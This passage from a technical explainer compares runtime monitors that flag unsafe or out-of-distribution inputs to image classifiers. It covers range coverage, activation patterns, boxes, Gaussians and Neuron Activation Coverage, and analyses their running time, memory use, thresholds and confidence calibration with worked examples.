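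The January 2022 version of the paper uses the same confidence formula for this method as for the range methods, $c = 2^{-\eta/\tau}$. In the range methods $\eta$ counts signs of trouble, but in this method it counts agreement, so the printed formula lowers confidence as agreement rises. This contradicts the accompanying explanation, in which more neighbours from the predicted class raise confidence.

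As a made-up example, suppose $\tau$ is 150, a safe input has 218 agreeing neighbours, and an adversarial example has 110.

| | Safe input (η = 218) | Adversarial example (η = 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed formula, $2^{-\eta/\tau}$ | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Reversed formula, $1 - 2^{-\eta/\tau}$ | 0.63 | 0.40 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the printed formula rejects the safe input and accepts the adversarial one. The experiments cannot have used the formula as printed, because the method accepted 95.5% of safe digits and flagged most adversarial examples. The software must have treated agreement as a good sign, as the explanation does.

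One way to repair the formula is to reverse it, as Neuron Rank Coverage does, but then full agreement gives only 0.65 at this threshold. Another is to keep the exponential and count the neighbours that disagree, so that full agreement gives exactly 1. Both can produce the same accept-or-reject decisions with suitable thresholds, but the choice matters if a controller uses the confidence value itself.

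### Running time

Rossolini and colleagues measured how much each method added to the network's processing time per image. They used the clothing classifier and compared their methods with two existing detectors, VisionGuard and Feature Squeezing. Both rest on the assumption that small changes to an adversarial example will undo its effect. VisionGuard compresses the image as a JPEG, classifies the result and compares its softmax scores with those of the original. Feature Squeezing does the same with two altered copies, one smoothed and one with fewer brightness levels.

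| Method | Monitored layers | Added time | Total relative to the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Range | all three | 22.9% | 1.2 times |
| Neuron Rank | all three | 1,102% | 12.0 times |
| Neuron Rank | third only | 40.2% | 1.4 times |
| k-Nearest Neighbours | all three | 1,188% | 12.9 times |
| k-Nearest Neighbours | without the first two | 255% | 3.6 times |
| VisionGuard | none | 138% | 2.4 times |
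| Feature Squeezing | none | 237% | 3.4 times |

Multi-Range Coverage added somewhat more time than Single-Range Coverage, but the two increases were of the same order of magnitude. Of the two existing detectors, VisionGuard runs the network one extra time (100%) and Feature Squeezing runs it two extra times (200%). The remaining 38% and 37%, respectively, come from altering the images and comparing the scores.

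The methods did not all run on the same hardware and software, so the percentages allow only a rough comparison. The range methods and Neuron Rank Coverage ran on a desktop computer with an Intel i5 processor and an Nvidia GTX 770 graphics card, using the team's own extension of the Caffe framework. The ranking step ran on the processor because sorting is hard to do efficiently on a graphics card, and this probably accounts for much of the time that step takes. Nearest neighbours needed too much memory for the desktop, so the team ran it on a far more powerful Nvidia DGX Station, using Python and FAISS, a library for fast similarity search. Each percentage is relative to the network's own running time, so a powerful machine that speeds up the network more than the search makes the search look relatively slow.

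Operation counts do not depend on the machine. The layer sizes imply about 3.5 million multiplications per image. Single-Range Coverage adds about 30,000 comparisons, two for each of 15,220 neurons, which is less than 1% of the multiplication count. Most of the measured 22.9% overhead must therefore come from other work, such as moving data and starting extra steps on the graphics card. That share would probably shrink for a larger network.

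An exact nearest-neighbour search compares the new vectors with every stored one. For the 52,680 trusted clothing images, this takes about 800 million multiplications across the three layers, about 230 times as many as running the network itself. Searching only the third layer takes 26 million. Graphics cards do this kind of arithmetic very quickly, which is why the running time grew by far less than a factor of 230.

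A delay of this size can matter in a vehicle. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) gives the example of a car that processes ten images per second, leaving 100 milliseconds for each. If the network took 20 milliseconds and the measured percentages applied, Single-Range Coverage would bring the total to 25 milliseconds. Nearest neighbours on all three layers would bring it to 258, so the analyzer would fall further behind with each image. Leaving out the first two layers would reduce the nearest-neighbour total to 71 milliseconds, which fits if nothing else needs the remaining time.

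### Memory

The size of each signature depends on the number of neurons, classes and stored images, with each stored number taking four bytes. Single-Range Coverage stores 304,400 limits, which should take 1.22 MB. The files that Rossolini and colleagues exported total 1.28 MB. There are three files, one per layer, and each is about 22 kB larger than calculated, presumably because of the file format.

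| Method | Numbers stored per neuron | Calculated size | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Rank | 10 | 0.6 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Single-Range | 20 | 1.2 MB | 1.3 MB |
| Multi-Range, Q = 16 | 180 | 11.0 MB | 11.0 MB |
| Multi-Range, Q = 32 | 340 | 20.7 MB | 20.8 MB |
| k-Nearest Neighbours | 60,000 | 3.4 GB | 3.4 GB |

(The last row uses binary units, in which a gigabyte is 1,073,741,824 bytes.)

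The last row assumes 60,000 stored images, the complete training set, but both trusted sets were smaller. For the second layer, 60,000 vectors would take 732 MB, which matches the reported figure, whereas the 59,309 trusted digits would take 724 MB. Either the software reserved space for every training image or the measured signature included images that the filter should have removed. The difference hardly affects memory use, but storing misclassified images would undermine the purpose of a trusted set.

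The network's weights and biases take about 6.5 MB. The Single-Range signature is a fifth of that size, and the nearest-neighbour signature is more than 500 times as large as the network.

The size of a range signature grows with the number of neurons multiplied by the number of classes, while a nearest-neighbour signature grows with the number of neurons multiplied by the number of images. Neither is practical for a large network if every position in the image counts as a separate neuron. For the first layer of VGG-19 alone, Single-Range Coverage would need 26 GB to store the limits for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and storing that layer's activations for a million photographs would take almost 13 TB. Recording one range per channel takes far less memory. The limits for the 94,059 channels and other units that Ma and colleagues counted in ResNet-50 would take about 750 MB.

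### Which layers to monitor

Monitoring fewer layers saves time and memory, but the effect on detection depends on the method. Rossolini and colleagues tested five combinations of layers on the clothing classifier and calibrated new thresholds for each. The unsafe inputs came from the fast gradient sign method, with a pixel change of 0.1. Single-Range and Multi-Range Coverage performed very poorly whenever the first layer was not monitored. Nearest neighbours performed about equally well with every combination.

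The nearest-neighbour method does not need to monitor the first two layers. Leaving them out reduces the added time from 1,188% to 255% and the signature from 3.4 GB to 114 MB. The range methods cannot be reduced in the same way because they depend on the first layer, which accounts for about three quarters of their signature.

The attack itself is the most likely explanation. It alters pixels all over the image, which pushes many first-layer neurons out of their ranges. By the last hidden layer, a successful attack has made the activations resemble those of the wrong class. The analyzer compares them with that class's ranges, so most of them fit. A nearest-neighbour search is more likely to detect the attack at this layer because it compares the whole pattern of activations, which may be unusual even if each activation is normal on its own.

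If this explanation is right, the range methods succeeded in this test largely by detecting unfamiliar pixel noise. An unaltered photograph that the network misclassifies has no such noise, so monitoring the first layer might not help with it. The experiment covers only one attack on one dataset, and the bounding-box results of Yahiaoui and colleagues show that the best layers to monitor vary with the kind of unsafe input. Cheng and colleagues observed in 2023 that most of the published methods they reviewed came without guidance on which layer to monitor.

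### Measurements on embedded hardware

A desktop graphics card poorly represents the small, low-power computer in a robot or drone. The closest embedded measurement to Single-Range Coverage comes from Sateesan and Dushku, who built a monitor on a PYNQ-Z2 in 2026. This small board combines an ordinary ARM processor with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. For each class, the monitor stores ranges for eight summary values instead of thousands of neurons. Two describe the input image, three describe the hidden layers (for example, the share of zeros in the first convolutional layer) and three come from the softmax scores. The monitor flags an input if any value falls outside its range for the predicted class.

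The circuit occupies about 7% of the chip's logic and needs 720 bytes of settings, compared with 1.2 MB for the limits in the Single-Range signature. Its estimated on-chip power is 151 milliwatts. A decision takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the circuit's highest supported speed. This covers only comparing the eight values with ranges. Calculating the values takes longer, and the ARM processor does it in software while also running the network.

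The saving reduces detection. With false alarms on 1% of normal images, the monitor flagged 13.6% of the house-number photographs and 1.3% of successful attacks with the fast gradient sign method. It was much better at recognising damage to the network itself, flagging an average of 88% of inputs when random changes to the stored weights had seriously reduced accuracy. Sateesan and Dushku also tested whether more detailed summaries would help with unfamiliar images. They gave the mean activation of every convolutional channel to a different detector, which measures distance from the class average. This increased the number of values from 8 to 232 but raised detection of house numbers only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

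Nearest-neighbour searches are slow on small devices too, although the available measurement comes from factory inspection. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), PatchCore, a defect detector that searches stored image features for the nearest match, took 119 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia Jetson embedded computer. EfficientAD, which does not use such a search, took 35 milliseconds, but its accuracy collapsed when it had to learn new products one after another. These times cover the whole detector, not just the search. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) times the scoring step separately, though not on embedded hardware, and reports that detectors with nearest-neighbour-style searches were markedly slower than the lightweight method it introduces.

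The Pisa group's later work also targets embedded systems. In *Research on Trustworthy and Secure AI at the RETIS Lab, SSSUP*, Rossolini, Abbasi and colleagues (2025) describe defences that look for overactive neurons and are designed for strict time and resource limits, but the overview gives no timings.

The amount of data Single-Range Coverage has to move gives a rough idea of what an embedded version would need. For each image, the analyzer must read 15,220 activations and each activation's two limits for the predicted class, about 180 kB in total. At ten images per second, that is under 2 MB per second, a light load even for a small processor. The first layer of VGG-19 alone would require about 385 MB per second at the same rate.

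## Monitors built on activation patterns, boxes and distributions

Other groups compared live activations with those recorded on training data before Rossolini and colleagues did. Several came from formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs mathematically, and worked with carmakers or their suppliers. Their monitors usually cover a few dozen or a few hundred neurons near the output, and most only accept or flag an input. They differ mainly in what they store about each activation, from a single bit to a whole histogram.

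### On/off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record one bit per neuron, which is 1 if the neuron's activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The bits of a layer form a pattern. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all training inputs that the network classified correctly, whatever their softmax scores. At run time, it flags an input if the Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) between its pattern and the closest stored pattern for the predicted class exceeds a limit γ.

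Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the training inputs of one class produced only the patterns 11010 and 11000.

| New activations | Pattern | Distance | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.4, 0, 0.2, 0 | 11010 | 0 | accept | accept |
| 0.7, 1.1, 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 11011 | 1 | flag | accept |
| 0, 0.2, 1.5, 0, 2.1 | 01101 | 3 | flag | flag |
| 90, 140, 0, 20, 0 | 11010 | 0 | accept | accept |

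The activations in the bottom row are 100 times those in the top row, but the monitor accepts them because the pattern is the same. A monitor that stored ranges would flag them. Missing this change in scale is a problem because the proof by Hein and colleagues makes a ReLU network overconfident by scaling up an input. Once the scaled input stays in one linear region, its pattern no longer changes.

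The choice of γ matters a lot in such a small layer. Of the 32 possible patterns, the monitor accepts 2 at γ = 0, 10 at γ = 1 and 22 at γ = 2.

The software stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes/no tests, one per neuron. A lookup therefore takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns are stored. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the class output, measuring influence by the derivative of that output with respect to each neuron. In the last hidden layer, this derivative is the weight connecting the neuron to the output.

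They tested the monitor on the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier, which has 40 neurons. They published the share of digits flagged and the share of those that the network had misclassified. The percentages fit a set of 10,000 digits with 119 misclassified, which makes it possible to calculate the other rates:

| γ | Digits flagged | Misclassified among them | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
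|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

The unsafe inputs here are ordinary digits that the network misclassifies. Cheng and colleagues highlight the setting γ = 2, where the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of inputs and nearly a third of its warnings are for misclassified digits. But at that setting it misses 100 of the 119 misclassifications.

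The second test used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and monitored only the stop sign class, using 21 of a layer's 84 neurons. Raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the share of images flagged from 32.9% to 4.6% and increased the share of those warnings that were justified from 10.1% to 54.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 240 images, in which case the 54.5% represents 6 mistakes among 11 flagged images, too few to support a precise rate.

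Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) included the monitor in *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source toolbox for the safety engineering of self-driving cars. The toolbox organises evidence into a safety argument that runs from data collection to operation. For data collection, for example, it checks whether the images cover every pair of conditions, such as night and a wet road. Six photographs of a motorway near Munich covered 32 of 57 pairs. The pattern monitor provides the evidence for operation, and frequent warnings can also alert developers that road conditions have drifted from the training data. A proprietary version helped assess a component that Audi developed for automated motorway driving, but the paper gives no detection rates for it.

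### Allowing for small changes

Slight changes in lighting can make a familiar scene produce a new activation pattern. Cheng encountered this problem when deploying monitors on a laboratory race track, and describes a remedy in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020). For each training input, the software calculates the lowest and highest activation that each monitored neuron could have if every input value changed by up to Δ. It then adds this range to the record instead of the observed activation.

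The six-neuron network from the first section illustrates the calculation. For the trusted input (0.1, 0.5), the first neuron of the second hidden layer has an activation of 2.2. If each input value can change by up to 0.02, the first neuron of the first hidden layer, which has weights 4 and 1, can change by up to 4 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.1 in either direction. Its activation is 0.9 for the trusted input, so it stays between 0.8 and 1.0. By the same method, the third neuron's activation stays between 0.36 and 0.44, and the second neuron's stays at 0. The first neuron of the second hidden layer has weights 2, −7 and 1, so its activation is between 2 × 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.96 and 2 × 1.0 + 0.44 = 2.44.

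Adding the other two trusted inputs, (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), widens the neuron's stored range from 0.8–2.2 to 0.32–2.44. This method lowers the bottom by 0.48 but raises the top by only 0.24, because the network is more sensitive around some inputs than others. A fixed margin would widen the range equally at both ends.

The upper limit is slightly above the true maximum of 2.4 because it combines the highest activations of the first and third neurons, which no single input can produce together. In a deep network, such overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

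The same calculation works for on/off patterns. If a neuron's possible values span the on/off boundary, the monitor accepts either bit. Cheng also describes a version that uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four activation intervals.

This guarantees that the monitor will never flag an input whose values are all within Δ of those of a single training input. Cheng's formulation keeps one record for all classes, so the guarantee also applies to any adversarial example made by changing a training image by no more than Δ. Keeping a separate record for each class would remove the guarantee for these attacks, because a successful attack changes the predicted class and therefore which record the monitor uses.

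On the race track, the network had to find waypoints for the vehicle in camera images. Cheng reports that the method cut the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images per second, this reduces false alarms from about 3.7 per minute to 0.75, which is still 45 per hour. Cheng says that detection of unsafe inputs, which included darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, stayed "roughly the same", but gives no rate. Some other monitors in the experiment produced no false alarms, but they raised few warnings of any kind.

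### Boxes

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store ranges instead of bits. They cluster each class's training activations and draw the smallest possible box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its activations fall inside any box of the predicted class, and otherwise outputs "do not know". If the monitor covers several layers, the activations in every layer must pass this test.

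An input is outside a box if even one neuron is outside its range. With one box per class, the earlier limit on the average number of deviations, $2N/(n+1)$, is therefore also a limit on the false alarm rate. For 40 neurons and 5,930 training images per class, that limit is 1.3%. GTSRB has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, or about 912 per class, so the limit for a layer of 84 neurons is 18%. For the 15,220 neurons of Rossolini and colleagues, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless, which is a good reason to count deviations instead of rejecting an input at the first one.

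This calculation fits what Henzinger and colleagues found with traffic signs. GTSRB had too few images per class, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

The main experiment used networks trained on only some of the classes in a dataset and treated the rest as unfamiliar. It covered MNIST, F-MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, with detection and false alarm rates published as bar charts without exact figures. Adding the test images of known classes to the record eliminated the false alarms and often barely changed detection. The boxes had therefore been slightly too small, and most unfamiliar images that fell outside them were not close to the boundary. For a network trained on five of the ten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to eliminate false alarms.

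Boxes also need little computation. Checking 10,000 digits in four layers took 2 seconds on a laptop. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds for a single layer, and with a layer of 84 neurons it used up the laptop's 8 GB of memory. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add diagonal limits for every pair of neurons and so exclude some unfamiliar combinations. Octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, and they had lower detection and more false alarms than boxes in four layers.

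### Measuring the empty space in a box

Henzinger and colleagues left open how finely to divide the data. In 2021, Wu and colleagues added a measure, called resolution, of how that choice affects the boxes. They divide the box around all the data into a grid, with as many intervals along each side as there are data points, and calculate the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch.

One of their examples has five points. Three are at (0.1, 0.5), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.8), and the other two are further right and lower down, at (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3). A single box around all five has 5 × 5 = 25 cells. A smaller box around the first three points touches 4 cells, and one around the other two touches 3. Together, the two smaller boxes cover 7/25, or 0.28, of the original box, so clustering has removed 72% of the accepted space. A very low fraction is not necessarily better, because putting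 a separate box around each point would leave almost no empty space inside the boxes and reject nearly every new point.

Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the activations of misclassified training inputs. The monitor accepts an input that lies only in a box for correct answers, reports "uncertainty" if it also lies in a box for incorrect ones, and rejects everything else. Another of their examples shows how the monitor's output depends on clustering. Four correctly classified inputs have activations of (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), and two misclassified inputs have activations of (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct points also contains both misclassified ones, so the monitor could only report uncertainty for them. With one box for each pair of correct points, it rejects both misclassified inputs.

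Their main test mixed 10,000 MNIST digits with 10,000 F-MNIST clothing images and compared 480 monitors with different classes, layers and cluster sizes. The results, again in graphs, show very few false alarms but many missed images, and smaller clusters reduced the misses. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit classifier and usually the fourth layer from the end for a clothing classifier. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues criticise their own use of clothing as the only unfamiliar input for a digit classifier, and the same criticism applies here.

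### One Gaussian per neuron

*Gaussian-Based Runtime Detection of Out-of-distribution Inputs for Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that stores the mean and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activations for each class, instead of the lowest and highest activations. The monitor flags an input if too few neurons have activations within 2σ of their means.

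Outliers affect this range much less. In the earlier example, one strange image raised the upper limit of a neuron's range from 3 to 10. If the other 5,929 images have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that image raises the upper limit of the 2σ range from 2.50 to only 2.53.

But ordinary activations often fall outside the 2σ range. About 5% do if they follow a Gaussian distribution, so in a layer of 40 neurons, a safe input produces an average of two deviations. The monitor therefore needs a vote across neurons and cannot reject an input for a single deviation. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues calls the Gaussian assumption arbitrary and recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that no more than 25% of activations lie outside 2σ. Lowering that limit to 5% requires a range of about 4.5σ in each direction, which would let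 more unsafe inputs through.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST networks that had not seen some of the digits during training.

| Monitored layers | Detection rate | Published false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| Sixth | 69.2% | 5.3% |
| Seventh | 73.0% | 5.4% |
| Eighth (last hidden) | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| Fifth to eighth | 80.0% | 9.8% |

The right-hand column is ambiguous because Hashemi and colleagues call it the Type 1 error, which normally means the share of safe inputs that are flagged, but define it as a share of all flagged inputs. In a separate comparison, they adjusted their monitor to produce about as many false alarms as the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. Its detection rate was mostly similar or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. They still considered the occasional low detection rates and high false alarm rates of both methods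 a problem for industrial use.

As with Single-Range Coverage, separate checks cannot reveal an unusual combination. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. (These could be values before ReLU, which can be negative.) The activations (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both get two votes, although the second pair is very unusual. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

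$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. It gives 1.5 for the first pair and 6.7 for the second. Hashemi and colleagues suggest it as an extension but warn that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate for many neurons.

### Neuron Activation Coverage

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, return to the idea behind Multi-Range Coverage, which is to score an activation by how common it was in training. They first combine each activation $z_i$ with its influence on the network's answer:

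$$\hat z_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_i}}, \qquad g_i = z_i\,\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\|p)$ measures how far the softmax scores $p$ are from an even spread $u$, and α controls the steepness of the curve. The result $\hat z_i$, which the paper calls the neuron's state, always lies between 0 and 1. A histogram of the states on training inputs gives a density κ, and the neuron's coverage score is

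$$\Phi_i = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(\hat z_i),\, r)}{r}.$$

Any state with a density of at least $r$ gets the full score of 1. The counts from the earlier example of barred and unbarred 7s show how this differs from Multi-Range Coverage. Suppose 1,000 training states fall into four intervals, each 0.25 wide, and $r$ is 0.5.

| Training inputs in the interval | Density κ | Coverage score | Multi-Range cost |
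|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 240 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.76 |

Both common intervals receive the maximum score, so ordinary inputs no longer build up a large penalty. The monitor averages the scores within each layer and adds up the averages. Unlike most of the other methods, it keeps one record for all classes. Its histograms needed only 1,000 training images for the convolutional networks.

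Liu and colleagues report the percentage of out-of-distribution images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. Subtracting that percentage from 100% gives the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate. The next table shows the average detection rate over four sets of unfamiliar images: digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The ViM detector combines activations with the class outputs.

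| Network trained on | Neuron Activation Coverage | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.7% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.9% | 46.4% | 49.3% |

The method's weakness on the CIFAR-100 network is not apparent from the averages. It detected only 26.4% of the scenes there, whereas a variant of the Mahalanobis distance detected 46.4%.

With one block of layers monitored on ImageNet, adding the influence term to the raw activations cut the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed from 35.7% to 16.6%. For CIFAR-100, monitoring only the last block of layers detected 14.2% of unfamiliar images, and adding the block before it raised this to 55.1%. Monitoring only the layers nearest the output, as the on/off monitor did, is therefore risky. The method also needs careful tuning. For CIFAR-10, with only the last block monitored, raising α from 100 to 1,000 reduced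 detection from 76.5% to 7.3%.

### Yes/no verdicts and graded scores

| Method | What it stores | What it compares | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | Patterns for each class | Distance to the nearest pattern | Accept or flag |
| Robust monitor | Worst-case patterns or ranges | Whether the record contains the new activations | Accept or flag |
| Boxes | One or more boxes per class | Whether any box contains them | Accept or flag |
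| Boxes with resolution | Boxes for correct and incorrect answers | Which boxes contain them | Accept, reject or uncertain |
| Gaussians | Mean and deviation per neuron and class | How many neurons are within 2σ | Votes, then accept or flag |
| Neuron Activation Coverage | A histogram per neuron | How common each state was | Graded score |

Several of the yes/no monitors discard a graded value they could output. A pattern monitor could output the Hamming distance. For boxes, Henzinger and colleagues calculate how much a box would have to grow to include the new point. If a neuron's range is 0 to 4, the box extends 2 from its centre. An activation of 5 is 3 from the centre, so the box would have to be 50% larger. None of these values is a probability, and a vote of 35 out of 40 has no fixed relation to a confidence value of 0.875 from Rossolini and colleagues.

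### What a formal guarantee covers

The formal-methods papers call their monitors sound. For the on/off monitor, this means that every flagged input produced a pattern further than γ from every stored pattern of its predicted class. Henzinger and colleagues prove the converse property for boxes, that the monitor accepts every input used to build it. Both properties follow from how the software builds the record, so they would hold even for a badly trained network. On MNIST, the on/off monitor satisfied its guarantee but accepted 100 of 119 mistakes at γ = 2.

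Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that a monitor is easier to certify if we know exactly when it will raise a warning, because real roads will differ from any test set and so undermine statistical claims. This is a fair argument, but tests are still needed to establish how often the warnings will be right.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove a stronger result for boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class could enlarge them. With such boxes, any input that triggers a warning is guaranteed not to belong to the predicted class. But no finite dataset can show that boxes have converged, and the traffic-sign boxes clearly had not.

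Cheng and colleagues explain in their tutorial that a box can support a proof about part of the network. Suppose the output is a steering value equal to 0.5 times one activation minus 0.2 times another, and the box limits these activations to 0.8–2.2 and 0.7–1.5 respectively. The steering value must then lie between 0.1 and 0.96 for every input that the monitor accepts. If values above 1 would be dangerous, the proof rules them out for accepted inputs, but it cannot show that 0.9, for example, is the right value for the road ahead.

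### Which methods remain in use

The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues covers papers published up to April 2025, but it is about testing before deployment, so the evidence on monitors has to come from individual papers. Researchers are still developing box methods. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (2024), by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, combines them with Gaussians. Two of the 2026 monitors in the previous sections, the clustered boxes of Yahiaoui and colleagues and the small circuit of Sateesan and Dushku, also store ranges for each class. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, also by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, adapts a classifier monitor to networks that locate objects in an image.

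According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a team led by Olber revived on/off patterns in 2023, storing them as plain arrays instead of decision diagrams and using a graphics card to compare a new pattern with all of them in parallel. The team also summarised each convolutional channel before turning it into a bit, and set the on/off boundary from percentiles of the activations instead of at 0. The tutorial describes the result as state of the art at the time.

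Neuron Activation Coverage has the broadest published comparison, with 21 other detectors, and had the best average on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in 2023. Its lead on ImageNet depends on averaging the results from two networks. On ResNet-50 alone, its mean AUROC was 95.3%, below the 95.7% of ASH, a method that modifies activations before scoring. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, ASH scored around 50%, no better than guessing, while Liu and colleagues measured 92% to 94% for Neuron Activation Coverage, their own method.

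The main results for Neuron Activation Coverage do not include a comparison with on/off patterns, boxes or single-neuron Gaussians, so they do not rank those methods. As a rough comparison, the box counts of Yahiaoui and colleagues (2026) had an AUROC of 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on CIFAR-100 for images very unlike the training data, against 94.6% and 87.0% for Neuron Activation Coverage. The networks and test images may differ, but the figures suggest that counting range violations can still perform about as well as a full histogram if the ranges summarise whole channels and the boxes are small enough.

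## Choosing the threshold, and what the confidence value means

Single-Range Coverage counts the neurons that are out of range and rejects an output when the count exceeds a threshold τ, because the confidence value c is then below 0.5. Rossolini and colleagues tuned τ on inputs they already knew to be safe or unsafe. This makes c usable for accepting or rejecting an output, but c = 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the output is correct.

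### Tuning with an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. These made-up results for one class give five points on such a curve:

| τ | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 99% | 79 |
| 5 | 8% | 98% | 90 |
| 10 | 3% | 95% | 92 |
| 20 | 1% | 90% | 89 |
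| 40 | 0% | 70% | 70 |

A perfect monitor would reach the top-left corner of the plot, with 100% detection and no false alarms. The AUROC figures in earlier sections are the area under this curve, so they summarise all thresholds, whereas a deployed monitor uses only one. A monitor can therefore have a good AUROC and still be useless at its chosen threshold. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of anomaly detectors for surveillance video, reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at ten frames per second, which is 89% of all frames. It warns that detectors with areas of 0.7 to 0.9 can produce more alarms than any human reviewer could handle.

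Rossolini and colleagues drew one curve per class and chose the threshold closest to the top-left corner. Their safe inputs were 4,500 test images, about 450 per class, that the network had classified correctly with a softmax score above 0.9. The unsafe inputs were adversarial examples from the attacks under study, 4,600 for the digits and 3,800 for the clothing. The researchers do not say how they measured closeness to the corner. Two common rules are to minimise the distance to it and to maximise the difference between the two rates. Both give τ = 10 in the table.

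Maximising the difference gives equal weight to a percentage point of false alarms and a percentage point of missed unsafe inputs. But if one input in 10,000 is unsafe, a point of false alarms affects 9,999 times as many inputs. The rule therefore minimises expected harm only if one miss is 9,999 times as harmful as one false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for a car, where a miss could cause a crash, but engineers should choose it deliberately. If a miss were only 100 times as harmful, the best threshold in the table would be τ = 40, which misses 30% of unsafe inputs.

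### Why c = 0.9 does not mean 90%

The confidence value is a rescaled count. The ordinary 8 from the earlier example gets c = 0.87 with τ = 10 but 0.76 with τ = 5, although the network's answer is the same in both cases. Retuning the thresholds changes the confidence values of most outputs without making any output more or less reliable.

The formula sets c to 0.5 when the count equals τ, whatever the chance of an error at that count. If τ is chosen to maximise the difference between the two rates, a count of τ is about as common among the safe calibration inputs as among the unsafe ones, because otherwise moving the threshold slightly would increase the difference. The digit calibration set was almost evenly split between safe and unsafe inputs, so within that set c = 0.5 would mean roughly a 50% chance that the input is safe. In a vehicle where one input in 10,000 is unsafe, the same value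 would mean a 99.99% chance. Even in the balanced set, the other values of c are not fitted to success rates. For example, c is 0.9 when the count is 15% of τ because of the shape of the exponential.

A confidence value is calibrated if outputs with values near 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time, outputs near 0.6 about 60% of the time, and so on. To test this, engineers need labelled inputs in the proportions they expect in use. They sort the outputs into bins by confidence value and compare each bin's average value with its share of correct answers. A plot of the two is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated system follows the diagonal. *VOLTA* (2026) credits a 2017 paper with popularising these diagrams for modern networks, along with a one-number summary, the expected calibration error:

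$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their average confidence value. Suppose a test on 1,000 outputs gave these results:

| Range of c | Outputs | Average c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 800 | 0.97 | 792 (99%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 120 | 0.80 | 117 (97.5%) |
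| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 47 (94%) |
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 0.20 | 24 (80%) |

The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.175 + 0.05 × 0.34 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.072. This made-up analyzer ranks outputs sensibly, but its lower confidence values are far too low. Engineers could correct it by reporting each bin's success rate in place of c, so an output with c = 0.6 would get 0.94. They would need more data first, since 47 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from 84% to 98%. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the share of unsafe inputs changed.

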